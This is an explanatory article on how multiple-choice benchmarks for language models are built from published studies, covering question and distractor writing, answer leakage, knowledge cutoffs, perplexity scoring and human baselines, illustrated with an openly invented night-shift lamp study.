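# Multiple-choice benchmarks built from published findings: writing the questions, writing the wrong answers, and reading the scores

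## What these benchmarks contain and what they are used to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to score AI systems. Some benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, draw their questions from the scientific literature. The builder takes a published study, turns its conclusion into a multiple-choice question, and tests whether a model can pick the real finding over wrong answers. Human specialists often answer the same questions so that their scores can be compared with the model's.

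The question below shows the form. It is made up, and no such study exists.

> Researchers gave 180 night-shift nurses either a bright lamp or a dim one to sit beside during the last hour of each shift. Over six weeks they counted the nurses' errors on a reaction-time task in that hour, and recorded how long the nurses took to fall asleep once they got home. How did the bright-lamp group compare with the dim-lamp group?
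>
> A. It made fewer errors and fell asleep sooner.
> B. It made more errors and took longer to fall asleep.
> C. It made fewer errors and took longer to fall asleep.
> D. It made about as many errors and took longer to fall asleep.

The complete question, including its options, is an *item*. Its *stem* gives the context and asks the question; here, it is everything above the options. The *key* is the option scored as correct, here C, and the other three are *distractors*. The *chance level* is the accuracy expected from uniform random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. An accuracy of 60% is therefore 35 percentage points above chance on a four-option test but only 10 points above chance on a two-option test.

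On the lamp item, C counts as correct only because the imaginary researchers reported it. C would still earn the point if they had run the study badly, or if a second team had tried it and found something else. Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) state this explicitly in *BioStudyBench* for a related test, in which AI agents (models that work through long tasks with software tools) re-analyse public data instead of choosing among options. A pass on that test means agreement with what the study reported.

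### Recalling a result and predicting one

A researcher could use the lamp item to test whether a model can recall the literature on shift work, or at least retrieve findings from it. The same item could also test whether a model can predict the result of such an experiment from the description in the stem and what it has learned about light, alertness and sleep. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, call a test of recall or retrieval *backward-looking* and a test of prediction *forward-looking*. Their examples are a student remembering when Lincoln delivered the Gettysburg Address and a table tennis fan predicting which player will win the next round. Their benchmark, BrainBench, is a set of two-option neuroscience items meant to be forward-looking.

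A predictor with a good enough memory or search engine could get every backward-looking item right. On a forward-looking test, even the best possible predictor would miss some items, because the outcomes depend partly on luck. In the table tennis case, a breeze can move the ball. In the lamp study, another 180 nurses would have given slightly different numbers, and if the true effect is small, the reported finding might have been the opposite. How many items the best predictor misses depends on how noisy the studies are.

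The two uses also differ in whether it helps when a language model blends fragments of many texts. On a question of fact, blending can produce a confident falsehood, which researchers call a hallucination. Luo and colleagues argue that blending is a virtue in a forward-looking task, since a prediction about a new experiment has to combine what older and messier studies found. That's a fair point about what the task needs, but it means that doing well on one type of test is poor evidence about performance on the other.

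How much the stem reveals also matters. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019), a set of biomedical questions, shows the test-taker a paper's abstract without its conclusion. The abstract still contains the results, so the task is to read them correctly, and Luo and colleagues class the benchmark as backward-looking. *SEMA-RAG* (2026), which describes a literature-searching system for medical questions, includes a version of PubMedQA with the abstract removed, so the system has to find the evidence. This version is also backward-looking, but it tests search rather than reading. A forward-looking item built from one of PubMedQA's source papers would give the background and method and stop before the results.

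Even then, which use an item serves depends on whether the test-taker has already encountered the paper, not just on the item's wording. For a model, the usual guide is its *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training data is said to contain nothing. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists cutoffs of October 2023 for GPT-4o and August 2025 for GPT-5.4, two of the models tested on its CUSP benchmark. By those cutoffs, if the lamp study had come out in March 2025, GPT-4o would have to predict the result, while GPT-5.4 might remember it. GPT-5.4 could still lack the result, because a paper published before the cutoff may never have entered the training data, or may have left no usable trace. Likewise, a sleep researcher who reviewed the lamp study for a journal is recalling its result, whatever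 the benchmark's builder intended.

Forward-looking items therefore stop being forward-looking as newer models are released. Li and colleagues drew their tasks from papers that first appeared between July and September 2026, just after the latest cutoff among the models they tested (June 2026). They note that this separation will no longer hold for models with cutoffs later than September 2026. The tasks will not have changed, but a score on them will be clean evidence only of agreement with a paper the model may have read. A benchmark is forward-looking only relative to a particular model's cutoff, so the label is incomplete without the model's name and cutoff.

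### Why builders turn to published findings

Writing hard questions normally requires somebody who already knows the answers, and at the edge of a field such people are scarce and tend to disagree. A published study avoids this problem because it already contains a question, a method and an answer. Jin and colleagues found that about 760,000 articles in PubMed, the main search engine for biomedical research, had a question as their title, and about 120,000 of those had an abstract divided into labelled parts. In these articles, the title supplies the question and the conclusion supplies the answer, both written by the same people. Published findings are even more useful for forward-looking tests, because no expert can write the answer key for an experiment that nobody has run.

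Multiple-choice questions are also easy to score, because a program can check whether a model chose C. If the item were *free response*, where the test-taker writes an answer without seeing any options, somebody would have to decide whether "the light made them more alert, but they slept less" matches the key. Easy marking has been the format's main appeal from early on. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, trace multiple choice to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914 as an efficient measure of comprehension, and describe the scoring machines that later spread it through schools. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers should move away from the format, but they too call its grading fast,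 objective and easy to automate. Multiple choice also lets a benchmark's builder give a model and a professor the same task without worrying that the marker will prefer one's writing style.

Scientific papers also provide a continuing supply of new questions, which builders of ordinary exams lack. Li and colleagues began with 404,019 PubMed records that first became public in a single three-month window. They could not use most of them, but a builder who needs only a few hundred questions can discard nearly all the records and collect more when the first batch is no longer new. Luo and colleagues recommend routine refreshes of forward-looking benchmarks for similar reasons, and say that nothing in their method is specific to neuroscience.

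They also say that building such a benchmark takes a lot of labour and human expertise. This is easy to forget when the correct answers are already published. A paper supplies the correct answer and most of the question, but none of the wrong answers.

### The claims that rest on the scores

A good score on a backward-looking test supports a fairly modest claim, that a model knows the literature or can search it. Forward-looking scores are used to support much bigger claims, the boldest being that models match or beat human experts at anticipating what research will find. Luo and colleagues make this claim in their title, and write that if models' predictions surpassed those of experts, "the practice of science and the pace of discovery would radically change." Their evidence came only from neuroscience, and from a task of choosing between two versions of an abstract. The Times Higher Education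 headline, *AI better at predicting scientific results than humans*, leaves out both limits.

Any such comparison needs a *human baseline*, the score of a defined group of people on the same items. The claim depends on the group, because "experts" could mean doctoral students, professors, or people whose specialty is close to the study's but not the same.

Experiments are expensive. If a model could predict their results, laboratories could skip the unproductive ones. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) have this use in mind for the questions about physics, chemistry and biology in *SciPredict*. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to AI research. Its hypothesis is that models can judge which of two research ideas will work better, and more accurately than human experts can.

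Similar claims now come from work that uses no answer options. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked models for numerical forecasts based on pre-registrations, the public plans that researchers file before they have results. She draws a lot from the forecasting scores, arguing that such forecasts can inform policy where no trial exists and asking what economics gains from research that only modestly overturns expectations if a model can already forecast the results so well.

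Wu and colleagues, by contrast, make a pessimistic claim in the title of their CUSP paper. The disagreement is partly about models, but it also comes from the tests, which differ in their questions and their wrong answers.

### Where the options come from and how the answer leaks

Builders have three main ways of getting options.

- **Fixed answer categories:** every item offers the same short list, such as the yes, no and maybe of PubMedQA, so the lamp study would become "Does bright light at the end of a night shift reduce errors?"
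- **An altered copy of the real result:** the builder changes the finding in the original text, for instance from "fewer errors" to "more errors", and the test-taker has to say which version is genuine, as in BrainBench.
- **Several written alternatives:** a person or a model composes a handful of other conclusions that the study might have reached, as in the lamp item and in CUSP's multiple-choice questions.

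Whichever way the builder chooses, there is a risk of *answer leakage*, which is anything that lets a test-taker find the correct answer without the reasoning the question is meant to test. Leakage can happen in two ways.

One way to answer an item correctly without knowing the finding is to use cues inside the item. The lamp item was deliberately written with such a cue. "Fewer errors" appears in two of the options, more than any other statement about errors, and "took longer to fall asleep" appears in three. Only C contains both. Each distractor is the key with one half changed, which is a natural way to write wrong answers, but it means the key shares a half with every other option. A test-taker who spots this pattern can pick C from the options alone, without knowing that the study involved nurses or lamps.

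*Options-only accuracy* is accuracy with the options shown and the question hidden, and it can be far above chance. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model on only the options of MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with ten options each. On held-out questions, the model picked the correct answer 41% of the time, against a chance level of 10%. That figure doesn't carry over to benchmarks built from published findings, but their builders also use language models to write wrong answers, as was done for many of those in MMLU-Pro.

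The other route is *contamination*, which is answer leakage through training data that contained the study or the item. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) use the word more strictly in *BenchMarker*, a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests. They count an item as contaminated only if the question and its answer appear online in the same or nearly the same words, and they deliberately exclude web pages that contain just the underlying knowledge. This definition is sensible for an anatomy exam question, which is meant to test knowledge of anatomy, but it is too narrow for a forward-looking item. If a model's training data included the abstract of the lamp study, it included the answer, even if nobody ever posted the four options online.

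Whether having read the paper counts as leakage thus depends on the use. A backward-looking test of recall is meant to measure whether a model remembers the lamp study, but in a forward-looking test that memory spoils the item. Cues in the options spoil the item in both kinds of test, and they can help people as well as models. Using newer papers doesn't remove these cues, because a builder can write an item from a study too recent for any model to have read and still leave the key in the middle of its variants.

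## Choosing the papers and turning a conclusion into a question with one right answer

Before searching papers for promising results, a benchmark builder should write down which papers qualify. The rules usually cover the date, the kind of study, and whether the paper describes its method fully enough for a reader to picture the experiment. For SciPredict, Sehwag and colleagues accepted only empirical papers that first went online after 31 March 2025 and had a clear experimental protocol. They excluded simulations and pure theory.

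Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, set quite different rules for their benchmark, MedEvidence. They built it from systematic reviews, papers in which specialists gather the studies on a narrow question and weigh them together. All the reviews came from Cochrane, an international non-profit whose reviews follow a standard layout. The team started with 6,709 Cochrane publications and kept 100 reviews. They needed an abstract for every study a review included, and they dropped any review with more than 12 references to limit the annotators' work. The 12-reference limit probably removes many of the questions that doctors have studied most, so a MedEvidence score mostly measures performance on questions with only a few trials.

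Who picks from the qualifying papers also matters. SciPredict's experts chose their own, and an expert who wants a challenging prediction task may well choose a paper with a surprising result. Suppose the obvious guess is right for 70% of the experiments in some field. A test-taker who always makes the obvious guess scores 70% on items from randomly drawn papers. If the builder picks half the papers because their results were surprising and draws the rest at random, the same test-taker scores 35%. Drawing all the papers at random from those that qualify avoids this.

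### From a conclusion sentence to a finished stem

Suppose the abstract of the imaginary lamp study ends like this:

> Bright light at the end of a night shift may improve nurses' alertness, although it appears to delay sleep at home. Hospitals should consider placing lamps at nursing stations.

There are two findings here and a piece of advice. The advice can't be the correct answer to a question, because no measurement in the study makes it right or wrong. Real benchmarks do include advice, though. When Jin and colleagues sorted 200 of PubMedQA's questions by type, 26% asked whether a therapy was good or necessary. One of their examples is "Should circumcision be performed in childhood?", where a "yes" is partly the opinion of the paper's authors.

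The builder picks one of the two findings, say the one about sleep, and goes to the results section to see what "delay sleep" stands for. In the imaginary paper, wrist sensors recorded how long each nurse took to fall asleep after going to bed. The average was 38 minutes in the bright-lamp group and 27 in the dim-lamp group. Total hours of sleep were the same in both groups. The next job is to sort the paper's contents:

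- **Known before the study:** light in the evening tends to keep people awake, and night workers lose alertness towards morning.
- **Done in the study:** 180 nurses, a bright or a dim lamp for the last hour of each shift, six weeks, wrist sensors at home.
- **Found:** 38 minutes against 27, equal total sleep, fewer errors on the reaction-time task.

The stem may draw on the first two lines and on nothing in the third. This is harder than it looks, because researchers write up their introduction and methods when they already know how the experiment came out, and the result seeps into their descriptions. Here is a draft that fails for that reason:

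> Researchers gave 180 night-shift nurses either a bright lamp or a dim one to sit beside during the last hour of each shift. Wrist sensors measured the sleep delay caused by the bright light. How quickly did the bright-lamp group fall asleep at home, compared with the dim-lamp group?

"The sleep delay caused by the bright light" is the answer. The slip is an easy one to make, since "sleep delay" might be the paper's own name for the measurement and the builder could have copied it across without a thought. A second draft fixes that and breaks something else:

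> Researchers gave 180 night-shift nurses either a bright lamp or a dim one to sit beside during the last hour of each shift. Wrist sensors recorded the nurses' sleep at home. How did the bright lamp affect their sleep?

The builder intends "they took longer to fall asleep" as the key, but "they slept for as many hours as the other group" is also true. The second option looks like a good distractor to anyone who has read only the abstract, yet a test-taker with the full paper open could choose either.

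The finished version names one measurement and one comparison:

> Researchers randomly assigned 180 night-shift nurses to sit beside either a bright lamp or a dim one during the last hour of each shift for six weeks. Wrist sensors recorded how many minutes each nurse took to fall asleep after going to bed at home. On average, how long did the bright-lamp group take, compared with the dim-lamp group?
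>
> *Key:* Longer.

The builder records the two averages and their source sentence with the item so that others can find them. The builder also needs a rule, set in advance, for when a difference is big enough to count. If the averages were 28 and 27 minutes, "longer" would be literally correct, but "about as long" would be the better answer. The usual rule is to follow the paper's statistical test.

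The two faults push scores in opposite directions. If one stem in ten gives the result away, a model that would get 50% of clean items right scores 55%, because it gets all of those items and half of the rest. If one item in ten has two right answers but only one earns credit, even a test-taker with every paper open gets only about half of those items, so the highest score anyone can expect is 95%.

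A second person should then check that the researchers did find what the key states, and that nothing in the stem comes from the results. Skipping this check is risky. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 question-answer pairs from a large set derived from Cochrane abstracts. All 100 questions were relevant, but only 86 pairs were fully consistent with the source. Another 6 were partly correct because of ambiguous phrasing, and the remaining 8 were neither. Abstracts of systematic reviews are among the most orderly scientific writing, so someone building a benchmark from ordinary papers should not expect fewer errors.

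### Letting the conclusion choose from a fixed list

The finished lamp item has only three sensible answers: longer, shorter, and about as long. A builder could use these options for every item of this kind without writing any distractors. Because the options would always be the same, they would give no clue to the answer to any particular item. A guesser can still benefit from the fact that some answers are correct more often than others.

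For PubMedQA, Jin and colleagues had two medical students reduce each paper's conclusion to yes, no or maybe. One student read the whole abstract, while the other answered with the conclusion hidden. They discussed any item they disagreed on and discarded it if they still disagreed. They labelled 1,000 items this way. Jin and colleagues estimate that as few as 1% of the labels may be wrong, reasoning that both students would have to make the same mistake. That assumes the students make mistakes independently, but a confusingly written abstract could easily mislead both.

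The hidden-conclusion check suits PubMedQA because the second student can still see the results. It does not work for forward-looking items, where a specialist has to predict them. A specialist who reads the finished lamp stem and guesses "about as long" has made a wrong prediction, which does not mean the item is flawed. A builder who discards such items will be left with a benchmark of results that specialists find obvious.

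MedEvidence has 284 questions, all with the same five answer options: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect, and insufficient data. Three annotators picked out sentences comparing a treatment with a control from the main results in each review's abstract, then rewrote each sentence as a question in a standard form. One question asks whether people given a certain vaccine have a higher, lower or equal risk of cholera after two years, compared with people given a placebo. The review concluded that the vaccine reduces cases, so the correct answer is "lower". The test-taker sees the abstracts or full texts of the underlying studies, but not the review. The test is therefore backward-looking, but it is still demanding because the test-taker has to combine several studies.

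Polzak and colleagues then checked that a person could reach the correct answer from what the test-taker would see. Cochrane reviewers give each study a weight when they pool results. The annotators kept a question only if at least 75% of that weight came from studies whose available text gave numbers for both groups and some statistic on the difference between them. They most often dropped a question because the review had pooled an outcome that the studies' abstracts left out or mentioned without clear figures. A builder who works from single papers can make a similar check by asking, for every question, whether the test-taker has the information a competent person would need to answer it.

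Jin and colleagues report how common each answer is in PubMedQA. For MedEvidence, the figures can be worked out from a later project. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) reused the MedEvidence questions to see how models handle absurd medical evidence, and removed every question whose correct answer was "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". Of the 203 questions left, 46.3% had "no difference" as the correct answer. That is about 94 questions, or 33% of the original 284. The 81 removed questions are split between two answers, so neither of those can be more common than "no difference".

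| Question set | Share of each answer | Chance level | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, 1,000 labelled items | yes 55.2%, no 33.8%, maybe 11.0% | 33.3% | 55.2% |
| MedEvidence, all 284 items | no difference 33%, lower 20%, higher 19%, uncertain or insufficient 29% | 20% | 33% |
| MedEvidence, 203 items kept by Mo and colleagues | no difference 46.3%, lower 27.6%, higher 26.1% | 25% (they also offered "uncertain") | 46.3% |

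The last column is the right comparison for a score. The best model that Jin and colleagues trained in 2019 got 68.1% on PubMedQA, which is 35 percentage points above chance but only 13 points above a program that always answers "yes".

The same comparison helps interpret a small experiment on MedEvidence. DeepSeek V3, the highest-scoring model, got 62.4% with the studies in front of it and 32.4% when Polzak and colleagues took the studies away and asked it to answer from memory. Always answering "no difference" would have scored about the same as the model did from memory, so beating the 20% chance level doesn't by itself show that it remembered much medicine.

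A builder can easily remove part of this advantage. Swapping the two groups in the lamp stem, so that it asks how long the *dim-lamp* group took, changes the correct answer from "longer" to "shorter". Doing this to a random half of the items evens out the two directions without losing any items. It doesn't change how often "about as long" is correct, because that answer stays the same when the groups swap. To balance that answer, the builder has to discard items or find more, and the set then no longer has the literature's mix of outcomes.

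### What it took to build SciPredict

Fixed answers also save time and money. A MedEvidence question took about 20 minutes in total to make. By comparison, Sehwag and colleagues put the cost of curating SciPredict's 405 tasks at 7,380 hours of expert time and $336,000, or about 18 hours and $830 per task.

Part of the difference is due to breadth. The tasks cover 33 subfields, 14 in biology, 10 in chemistry and 9 in physics, and about half the tasks are in biology. No single list of answers would fit both a cold-atom experiment and a study of animal behaviour. About 40% of the tasks are multiple choice, with three or four options. The rest ask for a number or a free response, and both were harder for models. Each free-response task needed a scoring guide and each numerical task needed an acceptable range, so the average of 18 hours includes work that a multiple-choice item would not require.

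The experts who wrote the tasks came from many countries. Just over half had doctorates and about a third had master's degrees. They drew on preprint servers (websites where researchers post papers before journal review) and journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. For each paper, they recorded the subfield, the experimental setup, the measurements the team took, a question about the outcome, and the paper's answer in separate fields. Another field held background knowledge, the principles and earlier findings needed to make an informed prediction.

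Those fields record the sorting exercise from the lamp example in a form that other people can inspect. They also let researchers test what each part of the stem contributes. Sehwag and colleagues ran every model with and without the background field, and including it raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. When the models wrote their own background first, most did worse than with none. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that the expert version supplies missing assumptions and narrows down the plausible outcomes. It may also give hints, because the expert has read the result before choosing which background facts are relevant. If the background for the lamp item were a single sentence on how light suppresses the hormone that brings on sleep, most people would get the item right. Having someone who hasn't seen the results write the background would show how much of the 3-point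 gain comes from hindsight.

Review came in stages. An initial screening removed tasks with any of these faults:

- the paper's first version had appeared on or before 31 March 2025;
- the experiment was a simulation or a theoretical derivation;
- the description of the setup already stated the answer;
- the wording was ambiguous;
- the prediction needed more information than the task supplied;
- the answer conflicted with the paper.

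In two further rounds, specialists checked that the setup was precise enough to reason from, the background was necessary and sufficient, the answer was clear and properly sourced, and the difficulty was appropriate. They sent faulty tasks back for revision and removed those they couldn't repair.

The two bad lamp drafts show the third and fourth faults on the list. A project with paid specialists still expected both faults often enough to screen for each by name. Screening for these faults does not make the right answers easy for specialists to foresee, and a separate group of specialists got only about 20% of the tasks right.

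### Asking for a detail instead of a conclusion

LitQA2, a set of multiple-choice questions in the 2024 collection of biology research tasks LAB-Bench, reverses several of these rules. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the successor to that collection, explains that each LitQA2 question requires the test-taker to find one specific paper and reason over its full text. The conclusion in the abstract is therefore a poor subject for a question. For the lamp study, a question in this style might be "In a six-week trial of bright lamps for night-shift nurses, how many nurses asked for a different seat?"

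No theory of light and sleep would help a test-taker answer that question, and this is deliberate. If the answer to a LitQA2 item were foreseeable, a test-taker could skip the paper. A forward-looking item, by contrast, is useful only if knowledge of the field makes the result at least partly foreseeable. A LitQA2 stem also has to contain enough detail to identify the study, whereas in a prediction test the same detail would help a model with a search engine look up the result.

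For the new version, LitQA3, Laurent and colleagues told their question writers, who held or were working towards doctorates in biology or related fields, to make sure that only the source paper could answer the question and that no other source contradicted the answer. Reviewers checked both conditions, and also that the question gave enough information to find the paper. To confirm that no other source contradicts an answer, a reviewer has to know the neighbouring literature, and a builder who asks about a paper's main conclusion would often find that another paper contradicts it. LitQA3 also drops multiple choice, which Laurent and colleagues describe as a concession in the original set that made grading easier.

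*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives LitQA2 results for a language model called CWM under two conditions. In one, the model answered from memory. In the other, it could use a search tool that already held every paper in the question set, and its scores were much higher. The first condition measures whether a model remembers an obscure detail, and the second measures whether it can search and read. Neither quite matches the task of a working biologist, who can't be certain that the library contains the right paper. Anyone quoting a LitQA2 score should state the condition.

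### Errors that come with the paper

A builder can follow every step and still write a bad key, because the paper itself may be overconfident, unrepresentative or wrong.

The mildest problem is that answer keys drop hedges. Jin and colleagues introduce PubMedQA with a question about whether statins before heart bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The source paper concluded that statin therapy "seems to reduce" it, and the key is "yes". MedEvidence's annotators labeled both "X may reduce Y" and "X reduces Y" as "lower". They labeled conclusions of "no significant difference" as "no difference", although a small trial can easily miss a real effect. They used "uncertain effect" only when reviewers wrote that they were too uncertain to judge.

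The boundary between MedEvidence's "uncertain effect" and "no difference" answers depends on how the reviewers phrased their doubts. Polzak and colleagues found that models did worst on the "uncertain effect" questions and often confused that answer with "no difference". They read this as overconfidence, and some of it surely is, but some could come from labels that careful readers would also mix up. Where the reviewers had rated the evidence, Polzak and colleagues recorded the rating next to the key, and could show that accuracy rose as the evidence got stronger. Keeping the hedge as a separate field takes little work and lets readers see the score on well-supported keys alone.

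For a single study, it is neater to ask what the study measured. The hedge in "appears to delay sleep" is there because the authors are unsure whether the result holds for nurses in general, but the measured difference, 38 against 27, is not in doubt. "Does bright light delay sleep?" would have needed the hedge. The finished lamp stem asks, in the past tense, how long one group took, so its key can be categorical without overstating anything.

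That works only if the builder has looked at the numbers, because abstracts can overstate them. MedEvidence includes a trial of the stimulant methylphenidate for fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease. Fatigue fell significantly in the group on the drug and by a smaller, non-significant amount in the placebo group. Showing that the drug worked better than the placebo requires comparing one group's improvement with the other's, and when the Cochrane reviewers made that comparison they found no difference. An item written from the trial's abstract would have "lower" as its key, while MedEvidence has "no difference". All 24 models in Polzak and colleagues' tally of this question got it wrong, and DeepSeek V3's answer of "lower" relied on the abstract's separate results for the two groups instead of a comparison between them.

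An accurate summary of a single study can also mislead. Another MedEvidence question asks whether more patients survive to leave hospital when untrained bystanders give continuous chest compressions than when they pause for rescue breaths. None of the three trials found a significant difference on its own, but their pooled results showed better survival with continuous compressions (ratio 1.21, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). The keyed answer is "higher", but a question written from any one of the three papers would have had "no difference" as its answer.

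Published findings lean positive because journals have long preferred positive results and researchers often leave studies that found nothing unpublished. PubMedQA gives imperfect evidence of this. Besides the 1,000 labelled items, Jin and colleagues made 211,300 more for training by turning titles that state a finding into questions. "A predicts B" became "Does A predict B?" with the answer "yes", and a title containing "does not" gave the answer "no". The answer was "yes" for 92.8% of these items. Journals' preferences explain only part of this, since researchers who find nothing may choose a title that doesn't say so. In MedEvidence, where reviewers go through outcomes one by one whether or not there was an effect, "no difference" is the most common definite conclusion.

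A benchmark's slant toward positive results matters to anyone using a model's score at predicting results to choose experiments. Suppose 70% of the items come from papers in which the treatment worked, but a laboratory's own ideas work 20% of the time. A model that always predicts success would score 70% on the benchmark but only 20% on the laboratory's experiments. Reporting accuracy separately for positive and null results would reveal the problem, because the model would get every positive item right and every null item wrong.

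Finally, some findings don't hold up when other researchers repeat the study. The past-tense lamp item would keep its key, because it asks only about those 180 nurses, but the key to "Does bright light delay sleep?" would now be wrong. In a prediction test, even the past-tense item is misleading. If 10 items in 100 rest on flukes, a test-taker who predicted from a perfect understanding of the real effects would get those 10 wrong and score at most 90%. A test-taker with a good sense of what researchers in the field tend to report could get some of those 10 right and score higher.

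Building from systematic reviews reduces this risk, because the other trials in a review dilute a fluke in any one of them. But a review can only appear after its trials do, and by then a model may well have read them. MedEvidence's reviews date from 2014 to 2024. SciPredict used papers so new that models were unlikely to have seen them, so hardly anyone had had time to repeat the experiments. A builder has to choose between an answer key that other studies have tested and one that a model can't have memorised. A forward-looking benchmark needs the second kind, along with a record of each item's source paper, so that when a finding is overturned somebody can remove the item and recompute the scores.

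## Two-option questions: the real result against an altered one

Once a builder has the paper and the key, the easiest way to write a wrong answer is to copy the paper's abstract and change the result, as in BrainBench. Luo and colleagues released that benchmark as a preprint in March 2024 and published it in *Nature Human Behaviour* that November. Neuroscientists made 200 of its items from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023, and OpenAI's GPT-4 made another 100. The headline scores come from the neuroscientists' 200 items.

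### Editing the abstract

The editors had to alter the main result by changing as few words as possible, and leave the background and methods alone. Usually they reversed the direction of the result or swapped the roles of two brain regions. Their instructions were to produce an abstract that was "empirically wrong, but not logically incoherent."

Here is the imaginary lamp study edited this way, with the original word first in each pair:

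> Night workers lose alertness towards morning, and bright light might help. For six weeks, 180 nurses sat beside either a bright lamp or a dim one during the last hour of each shift. The bright-lamp group made **[fewer / more]** errors on a reaction-time task and fell asleep more **[slowly / quickly]** at home. Bright light may **[improve / impair]** nurses' alertness, although it appears to **[delay / hasten]** sleep. Hospitals should consider placing lamps at nursing stations.

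If you read the abstract with the second word of each pair, it recommends lamps that make nurses commit more errors. A test-taker can reject that version without knowing anything about light, so the editor has to change the advice too. Reversing only the sleep result creates a subtler problem, because "although" then joins two pieces of good news. The real items need the same care. In one, six words differ between the two versions, including "low" and "high", "increases" and "decreases", and "OFF" and "ON".

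The instructions to GPT-4 include warnings about this kind of slip and about edits that might be true. For example, an editor might replace "hippocampus" with "striatum" in a brain-imaging abstract on learning. The striatum may well have been active too, in which case the item has two right answers.

Luo and colleagues also put a list of GPT-4's earlier mistakes into its instructions. GPT-4 had edited the opening sentence, which states general knowledge. It had also changed a minor non-significant finding instead of the main one, missed one of several linked changes, and written results that contradicted the conclusion. People and GPT-4 then checked all the items. Eight of GPT-4's 100 items matched a human editor's version word for word, which suggests that there are often only a few natural ways to reverse an abstract.

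### How a model chooses without being asked

Luo and colleagues gave each model the two versions of an abstract separately, each after a line describing the model as a neuroscientist. They measured each version's *perplexity*, or how unlikely the text was according to the model, rather than asking the model which version was real.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For an abstract of *t* tokens, perplexity is:

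> PPL = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Here p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to token *i*, given all the tokens before it. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities, flips the sign and undoes the logarithm. If the model gave every token a probability of one in eight, the perplexity would be 8. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice, and the difference between the two perplexities counts as its confidence.

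The gap in perplexity can be tiny. Suppose the lamp abstract has 200 tokens and the two versions differ by only one word. The model gives "fewer" a probability of 0.6 and "more" a probability of 0.3, and every other token has the same probability in both versions. The altered version's perplexity is then 2^(1/200) times the original's, or about 0.35% higher. If the original has a perplexity of 8, the altered version has 8.03, and the model's answer is still scored as correct.

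The text before the first changed word is the same in both versions, so it cancels out. The outcome depends on the changed words and on how well the later text fits them. Because the formula averages over tokens, adding a few easily predicted words can also lower the altered version's perplexity, whatever those words mean.

This method requires the model's internal probabilities, so Luo and colleagues could use it only on models whose weights they could download. Researchers still use it on small downloadable models. *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026) applies the same formula to original and altered abstracts from its field.

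The task was different for people, who saw both versions at once, with the differing passages in two colours, and clicked on a colour to choose. They also rated their confidence and their expertise on the topic, and said whether they already knew the study. Each person answered nine real items and two easy ones to check their attention. Luo and colleagues recruited 202 neuroscientists through social media and a newsletter, and excluded 31 for failing the attention checks, leaving the rating sliders untouched or admitting to cheating. The other 171 were mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty, with an average of ten years in neuroscience.

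### The scores from 2024

Fifteen models averaged 81.4%, and the experts averaged 63.4% over 1,011 answers. Chance was 50%, so the models' raw average was about 31 points above chance and the experts' about 13. Every model beat the experts' average in all five of the journal's subfields.

Luo and colleagues also looked separately at the fifth of answers where people rated their expertise highest. Accuracy rose to 66.2%. However, this group included self-ratings as low as about 50 out of 100. Very few of the answers can have come from someone who works on the exact question in the abstract.

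The fifteen models came from the Galactica, Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral families, released in 2022 and 2023, and are now several generations old. The result shows what models could do in 2024, and nobody can repeat the comparison on the same items with current models, because their training data extends well past 2023.

The experts and the models found different items hard. Luo and colleagues ranked the 200 items by the share of experts who got them right, and again by each model's perplexity gap. On average, a model's ranking correlated at 0.15 with the experts' ranking and at 0.75 with another model's. On the items that GPT-4 made, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.83.

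Noise explains part of the low correlation. With 1,011 answers spread over 200 items, each item's human score comes from about five people. If the items' true difficulty for people had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, sampling noise alone would keep the correlation below about 0.7, even for a model that ranked the items perfectly. That leaves most of the gap between 1 and the observed 0.15 unexplained. Luo and colleagues see the low correlation as an opportunity, since people and models that make different mistakes can do better together than either can alone. But the correlation would also be low if the models were picking up on something in the text that the experts weren't looking for.

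Luo and colleagues also describe both groups as well calibrated. They tested whether accuracy rises with confidence, and it did for the experts and for every model. They ranked the models' perplexity gaps without converting them to percentages, so the test can't show whether a model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% sure.

### What the controls rule out

Models might spot the altered abstract because the changed sentence sounds wrong by itself. To test this, Luo and colleagues showed the models only the sentences that contained a change. Accuracy fell sharply, so those sentences can't account for the whole score. Luo and colleagues concluded that the models were combining the result with the background and methods. That may be right, but the models could also have been using the other results and the conclusion, which the test removed too. Cutting the lamp abstract down to its sentence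 about errors removes both the description of the experiment and the advice to hospitals that reveals a careless edit.

Another possibility is that any neuroscience text would help by exposing the model to the right vocabulary. Luo and colleagues replaced the context with sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield. Accuracy was lower than with the true context but higher than with none, so general neuroscience text explains some of the benefit, and the rest depends on the particular study.

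A breakdown in the journal's supplementary material is more informative than either of these. For one model, Luo and colleagues tracked which version was ahead as the abstract went on:

| At the first changed word | At the end | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 63% |
| Wrong | Right | 20% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9% |

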